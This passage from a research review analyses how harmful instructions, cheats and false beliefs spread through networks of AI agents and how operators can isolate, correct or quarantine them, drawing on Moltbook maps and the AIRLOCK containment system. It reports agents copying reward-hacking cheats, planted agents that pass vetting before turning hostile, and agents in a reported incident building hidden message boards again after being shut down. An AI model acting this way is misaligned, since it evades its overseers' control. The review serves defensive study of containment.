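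A hardened bridge acts as a partial cut, so the earlier calculation of delay applies. If one warning reduces adoption from 61 in 80 to 12 in 80, it stops about 80% of crossings and delays the spread by 2.3 doubling times. Two warnings would stop 97% and delay it by 4.9. These estimates assume that a bridge responds to a warning as Vaid's agents did. Nobody has tested this on an agent between two groups.

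Repeated exposure weakens the protection. Baumann and Starnini give the probability that an agent with k contacts has adopted by the time m of them have:

F(m, k) = 1 − Π (1 − f(m′, k))

Here f(m′, k) is the chance of adoption in one decision when m′ contacts have adopted, and the product runs from m′ = 1 to m. The same reasoning applies when a bridge hears the same thing repeatedly from one contact. If its chance of adopting is 15% each time, as after one warning, it has an 80% chance of adopting within ten exposures. If the chance each time is 2.5%, as after two warnings, the chance within ten exposures is 22%. These figures assume that the agent makes a fresh decision each time, but an agent that remembers refusing might keep refusing.

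Even a perfect test record leaves some doubt for the same reason. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in all 84 trials, but that result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3.5%. At that rate, a bridge would have an 83% chance of failing at least once in 50 independent exposures. Isolation doesn't depend on the agent refusing every time, so it remains the safer choice for a bridge that is constantly exposed to something serious.

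Checking messages is imperfect too. Hu and colleagues found that review by the coding agent or a separate verifier reduced the number of cheats in delivered code, but verifiers also rejected some genuine solutions. Vaid's agents copied even rejected cheats, so a bridge should probably hold back what it rejects instead of forwarding it labeled as rejected. However, Vaid leaves open whether removing rejected work stops the spread.

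Restricting the form in which a bridge passes on information may also help. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the notes mostly did not pass on the habit. However, notes are not a reliable filter, because Hu and colleagues found that plans written by cheating agents could lead clean agents to cheat.

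## Where planted agents have most effect: simulations with model-derived behaviour

Calling a language model for every decision is slow and expensive, so most experiments on influence between agents use networks too small to contain large hubs. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by replaying recorded model behaviour in populations of up to 100,000 agents. The researchers placed agents that never change their behaviour at different positions in the network and measured how many were needed at each position to convert all the other agents.

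### The naming game

In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and each proposes a name for the same thing. They succeed if the names match. Nothing rewards agreement across the whole population, but one name usually takes over.

The agents in these simulations chose between two words, such as "he" and "she", and remembered both agents' choices from each of their last five meetings, which allows 1,365 possible memories. In earlier work, Flint and colleagues had described each memory to four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, all now old) and recorded how likely each model was to choose each word. Each simulated agent looked up its current memory and picked a word with those probabilities. Flint and colleagues found that this closely reproduced the behaviour of populations of agents that called the models directly.

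Passaro and colleagues used four kinds of network. In the fully connected, or "well-mixed", network, any agent can meet any other. In the second, every agent has exactly four contacts. In the other two, links are random and every agent has at least four contacts, but one network has strong hubs and the other has hardly any. With 10,000 agents, the network with strong hubs averaged 8.6 contacts per agent, and its best-connected agents had up to 100.

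For three of the four models, agents agreed fastest in the well-mixed population and slowest with four contacts each, taking up to 12 times as long. The network also occasionally changed the outcome. With GPT-4o, "she" won at least 95% of well-mixed runs, but "he" won most runs on the four-contact network. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when well mixed but always did with four fixed contacts. They again failed to agree when the simulation reshuffled the links before every meeting, so agreement depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly.

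### The critical mass

The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns a settled convention in at least half of runs. Passaro and colleagues filled every ordinary agent's memory with agreement on one word of a pair, while the committed agents always used the other word. They ran each setting 200 times with 10,000 agents. The table gives the median across the four models, eleven word pairs and both directions of change.

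| Position of committed agents | Network with hubs | Network with few hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Fewest contacts | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the network with hubs, an attacker who can choose the best-connected agents needs about a sixth as many agents as one who picks at random. The order was the same in every condition, apart from ties.

Counting link ends instead of agents explains most of the gap. In the network with hubs, the 2.5% of agents with 36 or more contacts have 55 on average, so together they hold about 16% of all link ends. A random 16% of agents hold about the same share, as do the 35% with the fewest contacts, nearly all of which have four. On the other network, the share is about 13% for all three positions. Each meeting takes place on a randomly chosen link, so committed agents seem to need a certain share of all meetings, and hubs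 reach that share with the fewest agents.

The number of agents needed also varied widely between models and words. Between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn some Llama conventions, while three QwQ conventions held until about 98% of agents had committed to the other word, even when those agents included all the hubs. A map of contacts can therefore show where a population is most exposed, but not how many committed agents it would take to change a convention.

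Tests on well-mixed populations can overstate robustness. Agents planted at random had to make up 28.8% of a well-mixed population to overturn the word that Phi-4 agents favoured, but only 12.8% of the four-contact network. For GPT-4o the figures were 16.6% and 12.2%. For Llama, however, the share rose from 23.7% to 30.7%, and the expected order across all four networks held in only five of the eight combinations of model and direction. Well-mixed tests also can't measure the effect of position, because every agent has the same position.

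### Would a bridge do better?

These simulations can't be used to compare hubs with bridges, because their networks are wired at random. Random wiring has no built-in communities for agents to bridge, and the agents that lie on the most shortest paths are largely the ones with the most contacts.

The calculation with link ends suggests that a bridge with few contacts would be a poor place for a committed agent. In the 23-agent network, a hub would take part in 24% of meetings and X in only 5%. But a word that one group has adopted can't reach the other group without X.

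*The Naming Game in Social Networks* (Lu, Korniss and Szymanski, 2010) comes closest to testing this. It used a simpler version of the game, with fixed rules instead of model responses, on a real friendship network of 1,127 school students divided by school and race. Without committed agents, 55% of runs still had three competing words after 10,000 rounds, and only 10% had settled on one.

Lu and colleagues then started from a state with three words and committed some students to one of them. Choosing students by degree worked best. About 1% of students was enough for everyone to agree eventually, and committing more than about 3% didn't speed up agreement. Choosing students close to the group that already used the word came second and choosing by betweenness third, and all three methods did much better than random choice. Hubs therefore beat bridges on this one network, which has strong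 communities and no extreme hubs, but Lu and colleagues expect the best method to depend on the community structure.

Both studies support guarding hubs against takeover in systems where agents influence one another through repeated, pairwise contact. They don't show which agents to isolate when a single exposure can pass on an instruction or a cheat, because neither study tested removing an agent.

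### Stubborn agents in small teams

Agents working as a team often argue towards an answer, and each one's opinion can shift gradually. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, model this with a rule that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed for people:

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) [αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

Here bᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion in round t and sᵢ is its initial view. The weight γᵢ measures how firmly the agent holds to its initial view, αᵢ measures how much of its current opinion it keeps, and wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that goes to contact j. Each new opinion is a weighted average of the agent's initial view, its current opinion and its contacts' opinions.

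If ordinary agents have no attachment to their initial views (γ = 0), a single agent that never changes its mind eventually converts everyone connected to it, even indirectly. Its position affects only how long this takes. If they do have some attachment, position determines how far the attacker gets. Abedini and colleagues proved that it has the most influence at the centre of a star, where every other agent listens only to the centre. It has less in a fully connected team and least at the edge of a star. At the centre, the attacker's share of the team's final average opinion is

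1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N

where N is the number of agents and ψ is the weight that the others end up giving to their contacts instead of their own initial views. In a team of six with ψ at 0.5, the share is 58%. The corresponding formulas give 31% in a fully connected team and 23% at the edge of a star, if agents divide their attention equally.

Tests with six language models produced the same order. Teams of six agents answered multiple-choice questions over ten rounds, with one agent instructed to defend a wrong answer. On average, that agent moved 65% of the others from a right answer to a wrong one when it was at the centre of a star, 33% when the team was fully connected, and 24% when it was at the edge of a star. The rule also explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the agents' changing opinions.

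The centre of a star is both the hub and the only bridge, so these tests don't separate the two roles, but the 23-agent network does. With ψ at 0.5 and equal attention, a stubborn hub would account for about 15% of the final average opinion and a stubborn X for about 6%. But nearly all of the hub's effect would be in its own group. It would move the other group's average opinion by only 0.1%, while X would move each group's by 2%.

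*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also planted one agent with false answers in teams of six. On simple factual statements, the other agents' accuracy after ten rounds was 67% in a star, 80% in a fully connected team and 84% in a chain. The fully connected team, which has the most links, did better than the star here and best of all the layouts on mathematics problems. Both results count against the paper's conclusion that more connected teams are less safe.

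The attacker's position may explain the results better than the layout does. Yu and colleagues' centrality scores match an attacker at the centre of the star and at the end of the chain, so their comparison changes the attacker's position as well as the layout. The riskiest layout can also depend on the model. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), which tested harmful requests to whole teams instead of planted agents, found that a star was riskiest for Qwen3-VL and a fully connected mesh was riskiest for Llama 70B. GPT-5.4 had a harmful-task rate of at most 3% in any layout.

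Operators can reduce an attacker's influence without removing the attacker. Abedini and colleagues scored agents on questions with known answers, then labelled every message with its sender's score. With Qwen3-235B, this cut the attack's success rate from 22% to 3%. The rate rose to 61% when the attacker answered the scoring questions correctly before turning hostile, and random checks afterwards brought it down to 8%. An operator who vets a hub only once, before deployment, could be fooled in the same way.

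### Which agents should carry a correction

An operator can also plant committed agents, which keep repeating a correction. Hubs are good places for them for the same reason they are good for an attacker's agents. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) found that in a team of 25 language-model agents, an average of 3.8 reliable correctors were enough in the best-connected positions, compared with 10 in random ones. However, if a corrector makes mistakes, those also spread further when it is at a hub.

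Ranking agents by degree can still waste correctors, because hubs may share many of the same contacts. Itkin instead places correctors one at a time, each where it most reduces the remaining error relative to the resources it uses. In the underlying model, where agents move towards the average of their neighbours, a version of this method achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction. On a random network, the method did better than choosing by degree. Itkin describes the positions with the highest scores as amplifiers and bridges. *Locating Debunkers for Rumor Mitigation in Directed Networks* (2026) likewise scores people partly on how much they add to the audience, since someone less central may reach people no other corrector would.

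A corrector also needs its audience's trust. *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (Boots, 2026) tested defences against simulated false claims about companies and found that combining advance warnings, trusted third parties and rapid correction worked best.

An operator who can write to every agent directly has much less need to choose among them. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), sending a correction to every honest agent cut acceptance of a false belief from 84% to 28%. Publishing refutations for agents to find cut it only to 57%, and a general reminder to think independently cut it only to 80%. Because more than a quarter of agents still believed the claim after the direct correction, planted agents that keep repeating the correction may still be useful.

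The best agents to spread a correction are often not the best ones to isolate. *Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks* (Radicchi and Castellano, 2016) compares the two on 51 real networks, using the one-chance-per-contact model that Akbarpour and colleagues studied. The researchers searched separately for the nodes whose removal best breaks up the network and the nodes from which a message travels furthest, and found little overlap. Messages that started from the best nodes to remove often spread less far than messages from the same number of random nodes, while choosing starting nodes by degree usually worked better. The best starting nodes also changed with the chance of transmission, so no ranking based on the network map alone could find them reliably.

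Choosing which agents to warn in advance is a separate problem, with its own best targets. *Network Prebunking Problem* (Furutani, Akiyama and colleagues, 2025) models a warning as making a person less likely to believe a false claim and more likely to respond by sharing a correction. On real social networks, the paper's method for choosing whom to warn reduced the spread of false claims more than methods designed for related problems.

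Isolating an agent can also stop corrections from spreading. If the operator of the 23 agents isolates X, a correction that starts at one hub can no longer reach the other group. The operator therefore needs a corrector in each group, and should put both in place before isolating X if X is the only way to deliver them.

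## What deployed agent networks look like, and the channels their maps miss

In the experiments and simulations so far, researchers decided which agents could contact one another. Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, shows which contacts form when nobody assigns them. As on the forum site Reddit, agents post in topic communities, called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote. People are supposed only to watch. In early 2026, several research teams collected Moltbook's public posts and comments and mapped which agents had interacted.

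### Hubs, short paths and communities

In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) drew a link whenever one agent commented on another's post or replied to its comment. By 4 February, there were 209,504 links among 22,021 agents. The median agent had five links, but one had 16,879. Two agents could share up to two links, one in each direction, so this agent had interacted with at least 38% of the others. Isolating that one agent would have removed 8% of the links on the map.

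Such a hub also shortens paths, because any two of its contacts are at most two steps apart. The average shortest path was 2.39 steps. Hubs linked mostly to agents with few links, and the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of a link was −0.185. This pattern favours isolating hubs, since an agent with few contacts may lose most of its routes when a hub is isolated.

Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, found the same negative correlation among 17,417 agents. They compared the network with copies rewired at random so that every agent kept its degree, a check that Masuda's email network showed to be necessary. The correlation was stronger in Moltbook than in the copies. Modularity was also higher, so Moltbook has communities that its hubs alone don't explain.

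It is less clear how sharply these communities divide the platform. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied the first 12 days and drew links in two ways, from comments and from posting in the same submolt. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller sample of 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments, and its reported average degree and density imply a network of only about 380 agents.

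| Study | Links and agents included | Agents | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | Comments on another agent's post | 14,067 | 0.30 |
| Ting and colleagues | Interactions in the small sample | about 380 | 0.35 |
| Price and colleagues | Shared submolts, 100 best-connected agents | 100 | 0.39 |
| Price and colleagues | Shared submolts, strongest tenth of links | 9,999 | 0.65 |
| Price and colleagues | Shared submolts, those with over 100 members left out | 804 | 0.90 |

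These scores aren't directly comparable. Price and colleagues calculated the 0.30 and the 0.65 with a setting that doubles the deduction for links expected by chance, so the same divisions would score higher under the standard formula. The 0.90 is the score for small groups at the edge of the platform, after the researchers had removed the large submolts that most agents used.

The comment networks look much less divided than those of Salathé and Jones, whose lowest modularity was about 0.76. In the larger comment network, 70% of links ran between communities, compared with 20% in Salathé and Jones's least divided network. Isolating a few bridges could not separate communities with that many links between them.

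In the network with a Q of 0.65, one community contained 7,291 of the 9,999 agents, and the other 78 communities averaged 35 agents each. Even if an operator closed every route out of the large community, an infection that started inside it could still reach nearly three quarters of all agents. Hou and Ji found communities closer in size, so this imbalance may come from linking agents through shared submolts.

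### Nearly half the betweenness in 1% of agents

The finding that seems most favourable to bridges is in *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026). The researchers collected 30 days of activity by 11,874 agents and linked agents that took part in the same burst, normally at least five agents acting on one post or comment within ten minutes. In this network, the top 1% of agents held 45.76% of all betweenness but only 12.34% of all degree. The researchers infer that a small set of agents in connecting positions matters more than activity alone would suggest.

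Isolating the top 1% of agents, about 119, would interrupt nearly half of the shortest-path traffic, which sounds encouraging for an operator who can isolate only a few.

However, the agents with the most betweenness on Moltbook could be its biggest hubs rather than bridges with few contacts. The two percentages are consistent with either, because betweenness is usually more concentrated than degree, even when the same agents lead both rankings. In a star of 100 agents, for example, the centre is 1% of the agents and has half of all link ends, but it has all the betweenness.

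Li and colleagues' results suggest that hubs and bridges overlap heavily. An agent's betweenness had a correlation of 0.875 with the number of links it had started, by commenting or replying, but only 0.410 with the number it had received.

Price and colleagues found less overlap in their network of shared submolts, where four agents appeared in the top ten for both degree and betweenness. The ten best-connected agents all had degrees within 2% of the highest. Betweenness varied much more, and two agents that were not among the ten best connected had 63% of the top ten's combined score. These two are the clearest candidates on Moltbook for bridges that are not leading hubs, but the network links agents that posted in the same submolt, and they may never have read each other's posts.

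Treating bursts as links also concentrates betweenness. A burst of nine agents creates 36 links, one for each pair. If an agent joins only one burst, its contacts are all linked to one another, so no shortest path passes through it and its betweenness is zero. Only agents that joined at least two bursts can have any betweenness. Some of them may connect separate groups, while others may simply be very active.

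Even a correct betweenness score doesn't measure the share of infections that isolating an agent would prevent. Agents in the burst network had about 50 contacts on average, so blocking an infection's shortest route would usually leave it another.

### What a comment shows about transmission

A comment is weak evidence that anything passed between two agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days. The researchers used a language model trained on human debates and social media to check whether comments supported, disputed or rephrased the posts they answered, and it detected none of these in 64.6% of cases. A model trained on arguments could miss other kinds of influence, such as copying code, but many of these comments probably passed little from one agent to another.

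The maps can also miss real transmission. An agent might read a post and act on its instructions without commenting, leaving no public record of the contact. Price and colleagues could retrieve only 100 comments per post, so their map lacks some links to the most popular posts, where hubs are likely to be.

Arrows on the maps point from the commenter to the author, but the content of the post travels from the author to the commenter. An agent that comments on thousands of posts is therefore heavily exposed, but it spreads what it has picked up only if others read its comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that no comment received a reply in 85.6% of the threads that had comments. Others may have read those comments without replying, but the threads show little sign of onward spread.

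An agent can look like a hub because it is very exposed or because it is widely read. Price and colleagues scored Moltbook agents separately for commenting widely and for attracting comments, and the two top-20 lists had no agent in common. An operator would have to choose between isolating the agents most likely to catch something harmful and isolating those with the largest audience. Agents that scored high on both measures would be the obvious targets, but Moltbook had hardly any.

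Most agents also left quickly. Half of the accounts Price and colleagues studied had less than two and a half minutes between their first and last recorded actions. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked only at agents with at least five actions and still found that 92.7% had stopped acting more than two days before data collection ended. A map covering several weeks can therefore contain routes that no infection could have followed, because one agent left before the next arrived. The map's top bridges may also have left by the time an operator acts.

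It is also unclear how many of these accounts are independent AI agents. Price and colleagues say that public data can't separate agents acting on their own from accounts run by people or simple scripts, and Hou and Ji call Moltbook a hybrid of humans and AI. Mukherjee and colleagues found 2,328 accounts, about a fifth of their total, linked to the founder's handle on the social network X, which they attribute to maintenance and testing. Accounts controlled by one person may behave alike without influencing one another, in which case isolating one would not change the rest.

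### Orchestrators and workers

Many agent systems built for work have a much simpler layout, in which an orchestrator assigns tasks to workers and collects the results. If ten workers communicate only with the orchestrator, it has degree 10 and lies on the path between each of the 45 pairs of workers. Like the supervisors in Xie and colleagues' experiments, it is both the hub and the only bridge, so the two rankings are the same.

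The hubs and the bridge are different agents once the system has another layer. If a coordinator talks to five team leads, each with ten workers, then each lead has 11 contacts and the coordinator has only five. But the coordinator has a betweenness of 1,210, compared with 495 for each lead, because it connects every pair of agents in different teams.

If every contact transmits and the infection starts with a random agent, isolating the coordinator limits it to one team of 11. Isolating a lead leaves that lead's workers with no contacts, but the other 45 agents remain connected, so an average of 37 agents would be infected. Isolating the coordinator, which is the bridge, is therefore more effective here. It is probably also less disruptive, since the teams can finish the tasks they already have. This assumes that the teams have no other connection, such as a shared code repository.

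### Channels that no map showed

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The incident also affected the AI company Hugging Face. The agents used other boards too, including one about five hours older.

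A map of the intended contacts would have been useless for choosing which agents to isolate, because it would have had no links and every agent would have had a degree and a betweenness of zero. Through the board, any of the 1,200 agents could have reached any other, which makes 719,400 pairs.

A shared channel can also lie outside the operator's systems. Wu and colleagues describe a separate case in which someone reconstructed a public wiki's history and found about 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. An operator can block its own agents from such a site but may not be able to remove what they have already posted there.

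Wu and colleagues, who work at Tencent, also audited 14 publicly documented set-ups for running AI agents on separate tests. Some kept the tests apart, but others shared resources that could carry information between tests. The researchers confirmed a working channel in one of these set-ups. Because they supplied the connection themselves and used no AI models, this check shows that contact was possible but not that agents would have found the channel.

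They then tested how agents respond to another agent's harmful work. In each of 20 scenarios, an agent had tools that could complete a task safely or cause harm. They compared a normal task, a direct request to cause harm, and an unfinished record of harmful work with the instruction to continue. In the main comparison of four models, the agents took the harmful action in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of cases after receiving the record. Every model took the harmful action more often after the record than after the direct request, by 5 to 45 percentage points.

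These rates probably overstate how readily an agent would adopt something it found on a shared board. A modified model had written the harmful records, and the test agents received them as the history of their current task. Each model faced each scenario only once per condition, so 0–5% means at most one harmful action in 20. The researchers did not observe an infected agent passing anything on.

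Still, by these figures, an outbreak might need few contacts. For R₀ to exceed 1, each infected agent has to hand the harmful work to more than 2.5 others if 40% of recipients adopt it, or to just over one if 95% do. On a board where all 1,200 agents read every post, a post would need to convert only two readers. But real readers have limited attention, and Niu and colleagues' work suggests that a larger audience makes little difference if each member reads proportionally less.

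### A shared file in the 23-agent network

A shared file can carry an infection between two groups even after an operator isolates the bridge between them. Suppose one ring agent in each group of the 23-agent network can read and write the same file, and neither talks to X. A map of messages leaves out the file, so X still has a betweenness of 121 and looks like the only connection between the groups. The operator isolates X and expects an infection to reach only 11 agents. If every contact transmits the infection, including contact through the file, it reaches all 22 remaining agents.

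The operator can add the file to the map as a node, with a link to each agent that uses it. The map then shows two routes between the groups. X lies on half of the shortest paths between them and the file on the other half, so X's betweenness falls to 60.5. To separate the groups, the operator has to close both routes, for example by isolating X and removing one agent's access to the file.

Treating channels as nodes also keeps the map readable. Price and colleagues needed only 12,039 links to record which of 10,191 agents had posted in which of 759 submolts. When they instead linked every pair of agents that shared a submolt, the same records produced about 32 million links. The smaller map also shows that only 1,191 agents had posted in more than one submolt, so only they could have connected two submolts by posting in both.

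It also makes channels available as targets, which an operator who ranks only agents would miss. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, one submolt, "general", held 63.4% of all posts on Moltbook. Probably no agent connected as many others as this submolt did. When Price and colleagues left out every submolt with more than 100 members, the remaining agents split into 99 communities. They filtered the data and did not test closing submolts, but the result suggests that agents were connected in large part through shared submolts.

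### Contaminated sources

Diseases can also spread through shared sources. Cholera can pass between people who never meet if one of them contaminates water that the others drink. A map of personal contacts would miss this route, and isolating the most sociable people would do little to block it. Treating the water protects everyone who drinks it and doesn't require knowing who the hubs and bridges are. Surfaces can also spread a virus on a smaller scale if it survives on them long enough.

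In both cases, the source can remain infectious after the person who contaminated it has left. Wu and colleagues note that stored files can likewise connect agent sessions that never run at the same time. Isolating an infected agent is then not enough, because its successors can still read what it wrote. The number of new infections caused by one harmful entry is roughly

R_channel = r × L × q

where r is the number of agents that read the entry per hour, L is the number of hours it stays available, and q is the probability that a reader adopts it. With 20 readers an hour, a lifetime of five hours and an adoption probability of 2%, one entry causes two new infections on average. If each infected agent writes one similar entry, the spread grows. Deleting entries after an hour would lower the average to 0.4, and the spread would die out even if all the agents stayed connected.

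Some sources reach every agent directly. In Moltbook's standard set-up, agents fetch an instruction file from the platform every 30 minutes and follow its steps. The maps of comments don't show this file. If someone put a harmful instruction in it, isolating hubs or bridges would achieve almost nothing, because the other agents would still read the file themselves.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the platform's instruction files to see what happened when the instructions changed. Around 1 March, a new version told agents not to post merely because they hadn't posted for a while, and daily posts fell by 48%, which the researchers attribute to that instruction. But daily posts had risen from about 12,000 to 32,000 after another change on 25 February, so part of the fall may have been the end of that surge. The researchers also had only four days of data after the new version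 appeared in the archive.

A sudden change like this could look like contagion on a map of comments, so an operator should check whether the affected agents read the same file before isolating anyone. The operator could also use a shared file to warn all of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents largely ignored general advice until it became an explicit step in the file, so a warning would probably work better if written as a step.

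### Links that form again after a cut

Even a complete map shows only the routes that existed when someone drew it. After an operator isolates an agent, the other agents may find new contacts, or the software may assign the isolated agent's work to a replacement. If X's replacement talks to the same two ring agents, it reconnects the groups even though X is still in quarantine.

Isolating a bridge is especially vulnerable to this because one new link can cancel the whole benefit. Once X is isolated, contact between any of the 121 possible pairs with one agent from each group would reconnect the groups. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of making contact, the chance of at least one new link would be 70%. Isolating a hub is less vulnerable because it lowers the other agents' average number of contacts from 3.4 to 2.9, and one new link raises that average only to 3.0.

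The July incident involved several boards, which shows that agents can share more than one channel at a time. Closing only the busiest board would have left the others available, and agents that had used it could have carried its contents to them. It is therefore important to act on all the channels together and to check stored files for copies.

A new link does no harm if it forms after the infection has died out, or after the operator has corrected the affected agents and cleaned their files. Until then, an operator who has isolated a bridge needs to keep watching for traffic between the groups, including changes to files that both can read.

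## Tests of quarantine and selective cutting in agent systems

An operator usually learns of a problem from an alert about one output or one agent, and by then other agents may already have read the faulty output. Several research groups have tested what to cut at that point, and none chose agents by degree or betweenness. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed tests, which used a system of the same name that traces where a faulty output has gone.

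### A record of who read what

On each computer in the Airlock system, a supervising program carries all messages, files and commands between agents and the outside world. It logs every task assigned, every item read or written and every outside action. A central controller joins the logs into a graph that links each output to the work that used it. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, the system counts all of its inputs as used.

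When an alert identifies a faulty output, the controller follows the links forward from it. Work counts as affected if it used the faulty output or other work that was already affected. An agent that read a colleague's report before the colleague saw the faulty output does not count as affected.

Suppose an agent in the first ring of the 23-agent network saves a wrong figure in a file. By the time an alert is raised, its hub and one neighbour have read the file, but neither has passed anything on. The operator can use the log to identify these three agents and pause them while the other 20 keep working. An operator with only a map of contacts might isolate X for its high betweenness, which would leave all three affected agents running.

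### The cheapest cut

Airlock can respond to a trace in two ways. Full quarantine pauses all affected work and blocks everything that work has produced. The optimised cut instead looks for the cheapest way to keep affected work from reaching protected actions, such as commands to a device. This is a minimum-cut problem:

minimise Σ c(a) over the chosen switches, leaving no route from affected work to a protected action

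Each switch a closes some of the routes, for example by pausing a task or withdrawing one permission, and c(a) is an estimate of the healthy work this would stop. The controller relies on a switch only if it is expected to take effect before the action it has to prevent, by at least 0.45 seconds with the standard settings.

Finding the cut with the lowest total weight can be very slow when one switch closes routes in several places. Airlock's switches are mostly nested, since pausing a task also blocks its output, and blocking its output also covers each of its permissions. The controller can therefore treat the graph as a network of pipes whose capacities are the weights. The maximum flow through the pipes equals the total weight of the minimum cut, and an algorithm found that cut in about 0.03 milliseconds.

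Isolating a bridge can be the least disruptive cut. If a hostile instruction has spread through all of the first group of the 23 agents, and all the protected actions belong to the second, isolating X is enough to prevent those actions. But if the only protected action is making payments, and one agent makes them all, withdrawing that agent's permission to pay also works. This may disrupt less work, because all the work between the groups passes through X. The instruction could still spread to the second group, since withdrawing the permission only prevents the payments.

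### Stopping the source is often too late

Zhan and colleagues compared strategies over 54 runs with a planted fault, using workflows of seven agents across three sites. Scripted workers rather than language models carried out the tasks, so every strategy faced the same plan and fault. A run counted as clean if no protected action relied on faulty information after the alert. The last column gives the median share of healthy work at risk that finished without a restart.

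| Strategy | Clean runs, out of 54 | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Block the source's output | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the source's future links | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the source's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop everything downstream in the plan | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Optimised cut | 54 | 100% |

Measures aimed at the source agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. When the alert came late, the fault had typically reached five tasks, or 48% of those it would eventually affect. Cancelling queued commands would have achieved little, because agents had issued commands for only 1 of the 76 harmful actions that could still be prevented.

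In a test with a home assistant, the effect of blocking a faulty schedule depended on timing. An early block kept the assistant from reading the schedule, and all 45 of its answers were correct. The same block, applied 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users, let through 13 wrong lamp commands, as many as with no block. When the alert came early, this simple block also did better than both Airlock strategies, which averaged nine correct answers because they usually acted after the assistant had read the schedule.

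Of these strategies, stopping everything downstream in the plan is the most similar to using a map to choose which agents to isolate, because it covers every task the fault could reach. Full quarantine covers only the tasks the fault actually reached. Both strategies were clean in every run, but full quarantine kept more than twice as much work.

Common agent software offers no such middle option. With Google's A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, cancelling only the faulty agent gave a clean result in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything always gave a clean result but kept no work. LangGraph, a widely used framework, can return to a point before the fault and start again. This gave a clean result in all 18 runs, but it kept only 16% of the work without redoing it and repeated 25 outside actions.

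### How much work the finer cut saves

Over 48 matched runs, the optimised cut and full quarantine differed by an average of only 4.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.185). The medians of 83% and 100% make the cut look better than this average does. The two also preserved similar amounts of work when spread was moderate. Full quarantine needed fewer than half as many control messages, so it is a reasonable default.

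In ten runs of one workflow with dense spread, affected tasks kept taking unauthorised actions and starting new tasks. Full quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work, while the optimised cut kept 100%. This gain may be specific to that workflow, because in 1,860 paired simulations with this type of spread, the optimised cut kept 0.76 percentage points less work than full quarantine, although slightly more of its runs were clean.

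Zhan and colleagues also tested language-model agents that controlled real lamps and posted announcements for meeting rooms. The agents accepted a corrupted calendar booking in every run where the researchers planted one. Full quarantine and the optimised cut both prevented all wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert. When the error entered through the planner, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the optimised cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

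The optimised cut keeps more agents available partly by letting affected ones keep communicating. In the home assistant test with a late alert, the assistant gave about 33 answers per run that relied on the faulty schedule, because the researchers had not classed answers as protected, while full quarantine allowed none. If the problem is a hostile instruction instead of a wrong schedule, an answer can infect any agent that reads it, so an operator should protect messages between agents as well as outside actions.

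### When the trace is late or incomplete

Airlock's guarantees depend on agents not adapting to evade it and on all relevant traffic passing through its supervising programs. A hidden message board would violate the second condition. Zhan and colleagues report that in the July incident at OpenAI, stopping the experiments and wiping the shared repository did not end contact between the agents, because new agents built another board within two days.

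The log also has to arrive faster than the fault spreads. In a stress test with 63 agents, only 1 of 22 runs was clean. When those agents ran on 63 separate sites, log entries typically reached the controller 52 to 91 seconds late. The controller never wrongly declared a fault contained, but it couldn't stop actions that agents took before the entries arrived. A partial cut at a bridge could make up for some of this lag. By the earlier delay formula, blocking 90% of crossings delays the spread by about 100 seconds if cases double every 30 seconds.

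When an alert identifies only a symptom, such as a wrong final report, the controller has to trace backwards to the source before it can trace forwards. In 36 tests, it always ranked the symptom first and the true source second. Acting on the symptom alone was enough in 27 runs but failed in all nine runs of a workflow where the source had also fed other branches. An operator who is unsure of the source may therefore need to quarantine work that came from any of the likely sources.

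A log of what agents read can show which ones were exposed to an error, but not whether it influenced them. In a trial with three coding agents, three outdated passages led the controller to mark 11 of the 22 entries on a shared board as affected. A hub that reads everything will probably count as affected in most incidents, so full quarantine would often stop it even if it had not adopted the error.

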